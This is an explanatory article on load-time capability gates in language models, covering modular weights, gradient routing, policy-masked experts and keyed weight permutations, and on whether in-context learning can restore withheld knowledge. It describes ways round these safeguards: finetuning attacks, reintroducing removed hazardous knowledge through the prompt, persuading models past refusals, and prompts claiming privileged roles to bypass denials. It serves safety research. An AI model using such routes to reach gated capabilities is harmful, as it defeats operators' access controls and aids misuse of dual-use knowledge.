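# In-context learning and load-time capability gates in language models

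## What a load-time gate controls, and what reaches the model by other paths

Before a language model processes a request, a load-time capability gate determines which sets of the model's weights may run for the person or program that sent it. A hospital could load weights trained on patient records for a cardiologist and withhold them from the finance office, and an AI developer could do the same with weights trained on virology. But language models also pick up abilities from the text they are given, without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A load-time gate does not check that text, so how much it still restricts is disputed.

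### Weights, attention and the context window

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass. The probabilities depend only on the tokens in the sequence and on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has fixed. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) locates the model's "knowledge" in the weights. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

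During a forward pass, each token becomes a vector that passes through a stack of layers, each with two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector for the current token with "key" vectors for the current and earlier tokens, and mixes in their "value" vectors in proportion to the match. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of memory lookup, in which one weight matrix detects patterns in the incoming vector and a second supplies the content that goes with each pattern. According to Barolo, MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

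Both blocks add to the vector and do not replace it. Leaving out some normalisation, the vector at position $i$ leaves layer $l$ as

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the vector after the attention block has made its addition. This matters for gates. An extra MLP module puts one more term into the sum, and switching the module off deletes that term. Text placed earlier in the context contributes through the attention term, which stays on. Whether text can contribute the same thing as the missing module is an empirical question, but nothing in the arithmetic rules it out.

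The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so servers store them instead of recomputing them for each new token. *Comparative Characterization of KV Cache Management Strategies for LLM Inference* (Mamo, Kogiou and colleagues, 2026) describes this store, the KV cache, as the previously computed key and value vectors at each layer. Some systems also reuse caches between requests, a practice that *CachePrune* (2026) tries to make safer for privacy. A cache is context in processed form, and later tokens attend to its vectors just as they would to vectors newly computed from readable text.

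### Modules that an operator can load or withhold

In an ordinary model, the same weights serve every purpose, so an operator has nothing to switch off. A load-time gate needs a model that keeps some ability in a separate module. The lightest kind of module is the low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product is added to one of the base model's weight matrices when the adapter is loaded. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter on each access category of documents, each with less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model.

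Larger modules are whole MLP blocks. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets separate data owners each train one "expert" block on private data, against a frozen public model. The experts are then joined into a single system, and an operator can drop any of them. One use the paper names is a coding assistant whose suggestions should reflect only the repositories an engineer has rights to. Gradient-routed modules apply the idea to hazardous knowledge, using extra MLP blocks that each absorb one dual-use subject during pretraining. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a single training run with four such modules gives 16 on/off configurations.

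A gate selects which parts of a model are available according to who is asking, while a router selects among experts according to the input. Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the router is a small network that saves computation by picking a few experts suited to each token. FlexOlmo has both a gate and a router. The operator fixes which experts are available, and the router then chooses among them for each token.

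FlexOlmo and the gradient-routed models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) use the same attention layers in every configuration. A user who is denied access to some modules therefore still gets a model with the layers that let it use context.

Gates of this kind are still mostly research prototypes. Anthropic has not applied gradient-routed modules to any production model and is not sure it ever will. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a working service for one private adapter, but leaves to future work how to define what a client is permitted to use across several owners' adapters.

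### Learning from the prompt

The term "in-context learning" became common with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model each task purely as text, without updating its weights. The text contained an instruction alone (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), or as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

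A capable model can learn an invented notation from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "3 ~ 1 = 8", "2 ~ 5 = 14" and "6 ~ 0 = 12", and ends with "4 ~ 5 =". The model infers that the sign means "add the two numbers and double the result" and answers 18, even if no training text used the sign that way. Without the three examples, it could not determine what the sign means.

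The weights already held addition and doubling, and the examples in the prompt supplied a rule for combining them. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model in this position learns a new task or recognises a pattern it met in training. The difference matters a lot for a gate, because if the model can only use context to apply abilities already in the loaded weights, context cannot replace what a withheld module would have provided.

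Learning from context is also less reliable than the toy example suggests. *CL-bench* (2026) uses 1,899 tasks to test whether models can learn new knowledge from a supplied context and apply it correctly. The best model it evaluated, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models have come out since, so this may no longer be the best score, but it suggests that the skill is hard.

Context windows have grown since GPT-3, which had room for 2,048 tokens. According to Barolo, GPT-5 has a window of 400,000 tokens, of which 272,000 are for input. That is enough for a textbook or thousands of short examples.

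### One request through a gated system

AdapterSwap is a convenient system to follow, because its access check is simple. Fleshman and colleagues imagine a cardiologist and a finance officer at the same hospital, who both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. With the surrounding steps of an ordinary chat service filled in, the finance officer's request goes like this:

1. The server establishes who is asking and looks up the access categories. The finance officer may use payroll and supply data, but not patient records.
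2. A retrieval model ranks the adapters by relevance to the question. The server strikes out those the officer may not use and joins the best of the rest to the base model. For the patient-records adapter the gate is now in its "deny" state; for the cardiologist it would be in "allow".
3. The server assembles the context: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the question, and whatever files, search results or saved notes the application attaches.
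4. The model generates an answer token by token, reading the whole context and filling the KV cache as it goes.

The gate acts in the first two steps. AdapterSwap uses the wording of the question in step 2, but only to judge relevance; permission depends on the user's categories alone. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a key that comes with the input determines which adapter answers. A valid key can activate the adapter that reveals sensitive material, and a missing or malformed key sends the request to a sanitised adapter. Neither system's permission check covers what the model might learn from the rest of the context.

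When an AI agent does the work, steps 3 and 4 repeat many times. The agent calls a tool, the result enters the context, and generation resumes. The decision made at the start applies to every repetition.

The gate has a clear effect on the material it controls. Fleshman and colleagues gave four 7-billion-parameter-class models the first half of web documents and measured how well they predicted the second half, with and without access to the adapter trained on the site each document came from. Mistral-7B's perplexity (lower is better) was 1.9 with access and 28.2 without; Llama-2-7B's was 2.4 with access and 15.2 without. The models denied access did far worse even though they had half of each document in context. However, the adapters had trained for ten epochs on the same documents, so the test measures memorisation more than any broader ability. The runs without access also used the next-best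 adapter, trained on another site, so part of the gap may come from a poor substitute rather than from the loss of the right adapter.

### What can enter after the gate has decided

Ability can arrive through the context in several forms:

- Worked examples, from a handful up to the hundreds or thousands of a many-shot prompt.
- Retrieved documents, which a search system finds and the application inserts, such as a manual or a set of papers.
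- Skill packages: folders of instructions, reference files and scripts that an agent opens when a task calls for them.
- Agent memory, meaning notes and procedures that an agent saved in earlier steps or sessions and now reads back.
- Stored prefixes and caches, which hold attention states instead of readable text. Some come from ordinary documents; others are trained vectors that no document produced.

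Skill packages have been measured most directly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks, with and without packages of text and scripts written by people who knew the field. The packages raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% without any change to the models' weights. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. None of these models had a module withheld, so the result does not show that a skill package restores a gated capability. The average gain probably also overstates how much skills help in general, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which the packages made no measurable difference.

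A user who hopes to get around a gate this way needs a source that already contains all or much of what the module held. When Li and colleagues had three of the agents write their own packages first, all three scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no package.

### Hosted models and released weights

An operator who hosts a model runs the gate on its own servers, and every token of the context normally passes through those servers too. The operator could therefore examine, log or refuse the text, though it may not know where a pasted passage came from or what the user intends to do with it.

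A developer loses all of those controls once it releases weights for anyone to download. Anyone who holds the files can flip a switch inside them, so the developer's remaining option is to delete the module before publication, as Roland and colleagues suggest for open-weight releases. After publication, nobody oversees what enters the context, and users can also retrain the model, which a hosted service can forbid. Arguments about gates often fail to distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. A proposal to check the context as well as the weights, for instance, only makes sense where someone is able to check them.

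### Knowledge, procedure and disposition

"Capability" covers several things that a context can supply separately. Knowledge, in the narrow sense, means facts. Procedure means how to carry out a task, in what order, and what to do when a step fails. Disposition means whether the model will do the task when asked.

If a colleague sends the finance officer the cardiac payment records and the officer pastes them into the prompt, the denied model can average them, because the base model could already do the sums and lacked only the facts. But if a task depends on long practice, the model might have all the relevant documents in its window and still be unable to use them well. Skill packages are meant to provide that ability. Li and colleagues distinguish them from retrieval because they add guidance on how to proceed, while retrieval adds facts.

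Most current safeguards work on a model's disposition. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers over inputs and outputs, but, as Anthropic points out, these measures leave the stored knowledge in place, and a determined attacker may bypass them by persuading the model. A load-time gate removes the knowledge and need not change the model's willingness, so a model denied the knowledge may be willing to help but unable to. An attacker gains nothing by persuading such a model, but might succeed by giving it the missing information.

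Published measurements seldom separate lost abilities from lost facts. Roland and colleagues define a capability as the ability to perform a type of task, but they report how well the model predicts text from a subject area. Fleshman and colleagues report perplexity, which also measures text prediction. Worse prediction shows that the gate removed something, but not how much of the loss was facts that a user could paste into the prompt.

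The dispute over load-time gates is mainly about how much an operator withholds by turning a module off when the context is rich. Some argue that this withholds a great deal, because a prompt is a poor substitute for what training on a whole subject builds into the weights. Others expect long contexts, skills and memory to restore most of what matters, in which case the gate would control only one of several ways the capability can reach the model. A third group would keep the gate and add a second check on the context. Much of the disagreement is over the recovery fraction, which is the share of the withheld capability that a given context brings back and can be estimated by experiment.

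## The case for controlling capabilities through the weights

Supporters of weight-level gates argue that the safeguards AI developers use today are limited. Refusal training and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, and according to Roland and colleagues, developers have to retune them for every release. Anthropic adds that they are difficult to make robust without hurting performance on harmless requests. Developers also vet users to decide who may use which model, but this is coarse because it applies to whole accounts and whole models. A biosecurity lab that needs advanced virology gets either everything the strongest model can do or a model that is weaker in every area.

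*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as giving the public a model with the sensitive abilities removed or suppressed, while privileged users go through closed services or internal deployments. It cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cyber defence as signs that developers want to reserve some capabilities for authorised users. Where vetted and ordinary customers share one model, the same weights serve both groups and only the safeguards around the model differ.

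If a gate on the weights keeps a module from running, the module's weights play no part in the calculation, however the prompt is worded. An engineer can check whether the module ran by counting the calls to it, whereas testers can only sample a model's tendency to refuse, and an attacker may find a phrasing they missed.

This reasoning holds only if the serving software keeps the module from running and the module contains knowledge that the rest of the model lacks. The second condition is harder to meet because ordinary training spreads what a model learns across all its weights.

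Data filtering, which means never training a model on certain knowledge, is the surest way to keep that knowledge out. But a filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants five combinations of subjects has to train and serve five models, which is too expensive at the frontier. Unlearning, which adjusts a finished model until it stops showing certain knowledge, is cheaper, but finetuning (further training on a small set of examples) tends to bring the knowledge back. Modular methods are meant to achieve the same result as filtering with a single training run.

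### Choosing which weights learn from which text

During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and backpropagation computes gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to improve the prediction. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) adds masks to this step. The developer picks the masks according to the kind of text, and a mask of one lets a gradient through while a mask of zero blocks it. The whole network still helps to make the prediction, but only the chosen part learns from the text.

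The technique also affected words that Cloud and colleagues had not labeled. In one run, wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one dimension of the model's internal vectors in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included California as well as Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption, and it matters because nobody can label every dangerous document in a training set. They also trained a small model on children's stories, routed text from stories about forests into extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When only some of the stories were labeled, this removed the topic better than data filtering did.

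Selective gradient masking, a variant from December 2025, zeroes selected gradients so that text on the target subject updates only the weights reserved for it. According to Anthropic's summary, that work shows that a removable subset of the weights can hold the dual-use knowledge. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), from July 2026, handle several subjects in one model. Roland and colleagues adopted the 2025 work's practice of giving each group of weights its own optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes.

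### How GRAM trains and removes a module

GRAM gives each layer of a transformer one large core MLP block and, beside it, one small auxiliary block for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector that enters the MLP part of the layer, $E_i$ is the block for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is its switch. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core block is 6,400 neurons wide and each auxiliary block is 640. One subject's blocks across all 24 layers make up a module of 49.2 million parameters.

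The label on each batch of training text determines which blocks run and which weights change. The table gives the settings for the 800M model, except for the last row, whose settings Roland and colleagues used only in a separate test with missing labels. "Shared weights" means the core blocks, the attention layers and everything else that all configurations have in common.

| Training batch | Blocks that run | Weights that change |
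|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Shared weights, and the module if it ran |
| Virology text | Core and the virology module | The virology module always; shared weights in 50% of batches |
| Text without a label | Core and every module | All |

After training, the operator removes a subject by setting its switch to zero, or partly removes it by choosing an intermediate value. When the researchers gradually raised one module's weight from zero to one, the model's performance on that module's subject improved steadily, while its performance on general text stayed level.

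In Anthropic's short description, the general weights are frozen whenever the model learns from virology text. In the 800M experiments, they are frozen for only about half of those batches. These weights, which include attention, therefore learn some virology, and it stays in the model when the module is removed.

### Measuring removal in units of training

Roland and colleagues measure how well each configuration predicts text and convert the result into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss, a measure of prediction error, falls on each subject as training goes on. For any other model, they look up the point at which the ordinary model had the same loss. The compute ratio is

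$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_0, D)\big)}$$

where $\ell(M,D)$ is the loss of model $M$ on subject $D$, $M_0$ is the ordinary model at the end of training, and $L_D^{-1}$ turns a loss into the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach it. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that a configuration predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ideal is at least 1 for subjects the operator keeps and 0 for subjects it removes.

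A ratio of 0.6 may overstate how much ability the model has lost, because training loss drops quickly at first and then more slowly. If loss were proportional to the number of steps raised to the power -0.1, for instance, a model at 0.6 would have a loss only about 5% higher than the fully trained one. In practice, the ratio for removed subjects also stays well above zero, since much of what helps to predict a virology paper is general language that every configuration has learned.

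The ratio also shows the effect of freezing. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often restricted text could update the shared weights. With no such updates, kept topics scored 0.88 and removed topics 0.69. When restricted text always updated the shared weights, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Operators therefore have to trade clean separation against model quality, and the published settings lie between the two extremes.

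### Results from children's stories to dual-use science

The smallest experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and compared it with five models trained separately on filtered data. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, against 0.96 for the filtered models. On removed topics it scored 0.77, against 0.78.

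A sample from this model shows the effect of removal. The prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. With the module for alien stories on, the boy found a small alien in the yard. With the module off, he saw tiny robots at work in the fields. This second story was still coherent, but the model did not introduce aliens on its own.

The 800M model came closer to the intended use. Its general training data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four restricted subjects had about 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or proprietary codebase. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that the scores would reflect subject rather than layout. Averaged over five configurations, GRAM and filtering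 scored about the same on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, but filtering needed five times as much training compute.

A simpler method also nearly matched filtering without the extra compute. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for each subject on top of a model that had seen only general text, and in most tests the adapters did about as well as GRAM. They suspect that the set-up favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity for larger amounts of restricted data. GRAM was better when several subjects were on at once. Its virology performance held steady with all four modules running, while performance fell on every subject when the researchers added the four adapters together. But these results give little reason to prefer GRAM to an adapter on a filtered base if an operator only unlocks one subject at a time.

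GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data for a 400M model. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the shared weights learned virology from it. Both scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, where lower is better. GRAM ran and updated every module on unlabelled text and scored 0.60, though it did slightly worse than filtering on general text, with 0.96 against 0.99. The likely explanation is absorption, in which unlabelled virology papers mostly change the module that labelled papers have already made good at virology. Roland and colleagues leave open what happens when the label errors are not random. Such errors may be more realistic, because a classifier that sorts training data will tend to miss the same kinds of document.

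### Attempts to train the knowledge back in

A model that merely hides its knowledge should recover it after a little finetuning. To test for this, Roland and colleagues finetuned models with subjects removed on 512 passages from each missing subject. That is about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the 800M model's training data on the subject. They trained on the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result.

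GRAM resisted this finetuning attack about as well as filtering did, and better than MaxEnt, an unlearning method. In the stories experiment, which used a smaller finetuning set, the attack raised the MaxEnt model's score on the removed topics from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost full recovery. GRAM went from 0.77 to 0.86 and filtering from 0.78 to 0.87. This is good evidence that a GRAM module holds knowledge the rest of the model mostly lacks. However, the researchers describe their attacker as limited and expect that more data or compute would partly restore the subject even in a filtered model.

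They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, and it also fell after finetuning. Both trends favour the gate, but there are reasons to discount them:

- The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, Roland and colleagues note, larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.
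- The finetuning set stayed at about 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. It was roughly a fifth of the training text on a subject for the 50M model and about 0.2% for the 5B model, so the attack became relatively weaker.
- The two largest sizes had one training run each, and GRAM's score on kept subjects at 5B was out of line with the rest, probably because the researchers had changed how they accumulated gradients at that size.

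The denied model's absolute level of capability matters most for misuse. If the model can already do what an attacker wants, how far it lags behind the unrestricted version is irrelevant to the attacker.

### Checking that a denied module stays off

In the GRAM experiments, modules were turned on and off by hand, and nobody tried to defeat the switch. Huang and Singh (2026) test the switch itself in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. They start with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an already trained mixture-of-experts model, and freeze all of its weights. They add 16 private experts to each of two layers and train only these additions on examples of tool use (calling outside software correctly).

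Huang and Singh add zero to the score of each expert that a user may reach, and minus infinity to the scores of the others, before the router picks the highest-scoring experts. At the two layers where they do this, a denied request can reach only the original experts, and an authorised request only the private ones. The permission comes from a trusted field outside the prompt, and the system denies access if that field is missing or malformed.

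Studies of capability control often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others. Non-participation means that no private expert runs for a denied request. Training isolation means that training changed only the private experts. Measured benefit means that the private experts improve performance on a stated set of tasks.

The non-participation test used 64 attack scenarios. In some, the prompt claimed a privileged role or told the model to ignore the denial. In others, the permission field was missing or corrupt, or one batch mixed permitted and denied requests. The scenarios produced 96 events in which the system should have denied access, and no private expert ran in any of them. Counters on the experts themselves matched the system's own logs. The guarantee holds only if the surrounding software is sound, since a compromised identity service or router would defeat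 it.

Huang and Singh also put an ordinary LoRA adapter with almost the same number of trained parameters behind a permission check. The adapter should have been completely inactive when permission was denied, but counters recorded 1,225 calls to its matrices, compared with nearly 2.9 million when permission was granted. They added this audit after the main design was settled, and it covered only one implementation, so it does not show that adapters are unsafe to gate in general. An operator that never attaches the adapter to a denied request would presumably avoid the problem. Still, the result is a good reason to count calls instead of assuming that a denied adapter is inactive.

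Training isolation also held up. A checksum of the original weights was the same before and after training in all three runs on Qwen. The benefit of the private experts was much less consistent:

| Test | Original model | With private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls similar to the training data (100 cases) | 56% | 61% |
| Independent tool-use benchmark (75 cases) | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Sealed benchmark with complex constraints (160 cases) | 15.0% | 14.4% |

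The gain of 5.0 points rests on five cases, so it is weak evidence. The gain of 21.3 points is stronger evidence, with a 95% interval from 13.3 to 29.3, although the LoRA adapter reached 70.7% on the same benchmark. The sealed benchmark was the strictest test, because the authors fixed every choice in advance and opened it once. The gate worked perfectly there, but the experts behind it gave no benefit on those tasks.

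Private experts of this kind also meet only one of the two conditions for a useful gate. GRAM is designed to keep a subject out of the shared weights from the start of pretraining. Huang and Singh add experts to a model that has already been trained on whatever data its developer chose, so a user who is denied an expert can still do everything the original model allowed. They warn operators not to present a denial as proof that the user cannot get the underlying ability. They also say that retrieval systems and tools need their own permission checks.

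### A key for weights that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads a model can change a setting in its files, so El Feghali and colleagues propose making the restricted ability depend on the order of the weights. The secret key is a list of swaps that exchange attention heads and neurons between layers, covering about 5% of the parameters. The published files run as an ordinary public model, and applying the key rearranges the same weights into a model with additional abilities. The developer trains both arrangements together from the start, then finetunes the keyed one on private data while keeping the public one's behaviour steady.

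In a model with 180 million parameters, the keyed arrangement memorised all 400 invented biographies in a test set, while the public arrangement could recall none. An attacker who finetuned the public model on half of the biographies learned nothing about the other half. A partial key was almost useless unless it contained more than 90% of the swaps. These results are promising but come from very small models, the largest of which had 650 million parameters. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and they found that finetuning leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves.

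### The missing test with a helpful prompt

All the GRAM results measure text prediction. Roland and colleagues note that loss is usually a good guide to task performance, but they did not test whether a denied model could plan an experiment or find a software flaw. In the few example sentences they examined word by word, the extra loss fell mainly on specialised terms such as "fission" and "scission". This could mean that the model no longer understands the subject, or that it has mainly lost the vocabulary.

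Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use knowledge may also be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate the two. Nobody has yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, or shown whether the separation would remain after that training.

The largest gap is that none of the GRAM runs, including those in the appendices, gave a denied model a body of text on the missing subject and then tested whether the ability came back. The prompts in the appendices are short story openings, which supply none of the missing knowledge. The loss measurements do include some text on the subject, because a model predicting the end of a virology passage has the beginning in its context. But that context was limited to 1,024 tokens, and the published averages do not show whether the denied model's handicap shrinks later in a passage.

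Current models can read far more than that. GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens is about half the text that the finetuning attack used per subject. A denied model with a window of that size could read a short virology textbook in a single request. Reading a text once may restore much less of the denied capability than training on it 200 times. The GRAM experiments show that a denied model resists a modest amount of finetuning, but they do not show how it would respond to the same material in its prompt.

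## The case that context makes weight-level gates insufficient

The main argument against relying on weight-level gates is about two years older than GRAM. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that a user can describe removed knowledge to a model in the prompt, and that the model may then behave as if it had never lost it. They were writing about unlearning, but their argument also covers models that never saw the data. The paper contains informal definitions, two worked examples and reasoning, but no experiments, so how far the argument applies to a real model is an empirical question.

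### Two meanings of removal

Unlearning began as a way to honour requests to delete personal data. It succeeds at that if nobody can distinguish the changed model from one retrained without the records. Developers who use unlearning for content regulation have a broader goal: a model that nobody can use for a certain purpose, such as developing a bioweapon. Shumailov and colleagues restrict their argument to this second use. A model retrained without the dangerous texts meets the privacy standard by definition, but a user can still supply the contents of those texts in the prompt.

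*Position* (2026) objects to researchers' loose use of the term "machine unlearning" and keeps the retrained model as the standard. It accepts that a retrained model may still produce outputs like the deleted material if the same information remains elsewhere in the training data.

Shumailov and colleagues count everything available to a model as its knowledge, including the contents of the prompt and whatever a retrieval system could fetch. They define ununlearning as the use of in-context learning to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. In symbols, the claim is

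$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the model after removal, and $\hat{X}$ is the forbidden material. With a suitable prompt, the reduced model's outputs on that material are about the same as the original's.

### The tiger and the zebra

The paper's main example has six basic facts, which it calls axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops), and concepts built from them, which it calls theorems. An animal with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat, and a big, striped cat is a tiger. A big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

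Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can then restore the concept by typing "a big, striped cat". The developer could prevent this by removing "big" and "striped" as well, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

In the second example, which is closer to the real concern, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with explosive properties under another name, and a model that knows enough chemistry works out a recipe. Removing the chemistry too would stop the model from helping with high-school chemistry.

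In both cases the user already knows roughly what is missing. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe a case in which the user knows less. A developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people. Neither the user nor the retrained model had been given the person's health status. This case is also hypothetical, and the two papers share five authors, so it should not count as independent support.

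### From unlearning to load-time gates

The same argument applies to a load-time gate if $M$ is the model with a module allowed and $\hat{M}$ is the model with it denied. At best, denying the module leaves a model like one that never learned the subject, which is the standard Roland and colleagues use to judge GRAM. The reintroduction argument already covers such models. Better training methods could therefore bring a denied model closer to one trained on filtered data without making it any harder to teach through the prompt.

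Some developers of modular methods accept that weight-level gates are insufficient on their own. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, who introduced selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), do not expect it to outperform perfect filtering. They also expect it to be vulnerable when an attacker supplies dangerous information in the prompt, as filtered models were in the *Deep Ignorance* (2025) experiments. They present it as one layer of defence among several.

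Many real gates will leave some of the restricted knowledge in the model, so the user has less to supply in context. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, added removable experts to already trained mixture-of-experts models and trained them to move hazardous knowledge into the new experts. The original Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gives about 25%. Deleting the new experts lowered the score only to 62.9%, so about two-thirds of the above-chance score remained. A light round of unlearning then lowered it to 32.4%.

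For a prompt to restore a gated capability, four things have to be true:

- The loaded weights still hold the building blocks.
- Someone can supply an adequate description of what is missing.
- The model can combine the description with what it already knows.
- The result is good enough for the task.

Shumailov and colleagues argue mainly for the claim about building blocks. They largely assume the rest, although they note that some tasks can't be solved perfectly from a description alone.

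### What stays in the loaded weights

There is good evidence that related subjects share building blocks. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. One filter dropped only the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The stricter filter removed more biology knowledge, which suggests that the model had been learning biology from the neighbouring articles, but it also damaged knowledge of those subjects more. Filtering out a dual-use concept causes the same problem because, as *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out, its benign uses disappear too.

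Jin and colleagues measured this loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After they removed hazardous biology from three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the exam score, although they make up only 15% of the questions. On one of the models, Intern-S2, they compared unlearning alone with the full method, which also deletes the experts. The model scored 68.2% on those ten subjects after the full method and 85.8% after unlearning alone. On all other subjects, the two versions were only a point apart.

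These results support the zebra example, because the model lost legitimate biology along with the hazardous kind. But they also weaken the claim that users can easily reintroduce denied knowledge. A model that has lost 18 points on ordinary biology lacks some of the knowledge that a description would rely on, so the user would have to explain that as well. An operator can therefore make reintroduction harder by denying a wider area of knowledge, but honest users who need that area also lose access to it.

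### Who can describe what is missing

A tiger is easy to describe because each of its features has a name. Tacit skills, such as noticing that a cell culture looks unhealthy, are harder because practitioners cannot fully put them into words. The argument that context can replace a gated module therefore fails for these skills, since no prompt can describe them adequately. However, a module trained only on text does not fully contain them either. Its advantage over a prompt would be whatever it learned from thousands of cases taken together that no single document describes.

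The closest evidence concerns professional judgment. *CL-bench* tests models on applying explicit legal provisions and on weighing evidence to advise a client, with all the necessary material in the prompt. Models did much better at applying provisions, with Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 percentage points higher on those tasks.

Some bodies of knowledge are too large to fit in a prompt. The biology articles in the Wikipedia experiment came to about 137 million tokens. GPT-5's input limit is about 0.2% of that, so no single prompt could replace a module that had learned the whole subject. A user with one question needs only a small part of that material, but it can be hard to know which part. An expert may know, and a retrieval system might find it, but a novice could easily leave out something essential without noticing.

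The form of the description matters too. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested translation to and from Kalamang, a language absent from the models' training data. The main resource was a 500-page grammar with explanations and more than 1,000 translated examples. Removing the translated examples lowered quality by up to 8 points on a standard translation score. Adding the explanations to the examples changed the score by +0.7 points into Kalamang and −0.3 into English, neither a significant gain. For this task, worked examples were an adequate description, and a user with only a clear textbook account would have gained much less. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may make better use of explanations.

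Much of the disagreement about removing knowledge from a model comes from different assumptions about what the user already knows. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that if people fear a model because it has memorised facts useful for bioweapons, then removing those facts removes that fear. This is true for a user who has no other source. Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with a user who has the facts, or can describe what they lead to, and wants the model to do the reasoning. A gate could barely slow this user even if it completely stopped the first.

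### Using what the prompt contains

*CL-bench* is close to a direct test of whether models can apply knowledge they never learned in training. Experts based its tasks on invented legal systems and programming languages, altered real material, or very obscure sources. A model solved less than 1% of the tasks without the supplied context, while ten leading models solved 17.2% on average with it. So context gave these models abilities that their weights lacked, but they still failed more than four-fifths of the tasks on average.

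Most of those failures came from models overlooking or misapplying information they had been given, not from poor descriptions. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements for a correct answer to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements, and found only 0.4% that a reader could not derive. Yet twelve existing methods brought only limited gains over giving the model the full context.

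The models did worst when they had to infer laws from experimental data or work inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. Their scores also fell as inputs grew longer, which makes it harder still to restore knowledge of a large subject by filling the context window.

This part of the argument fails most clearly for weak models. If a model cannot follow a long technical document, giving it one will not restore much capability. This limits what existing gate experiments could show, even with a helpful prompt added. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and a model of that size would probably recover less from its context than a gated frontier model would. Newer models do not always learn better from context, though. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower on *CL-bench* than the older GPT-5.1.

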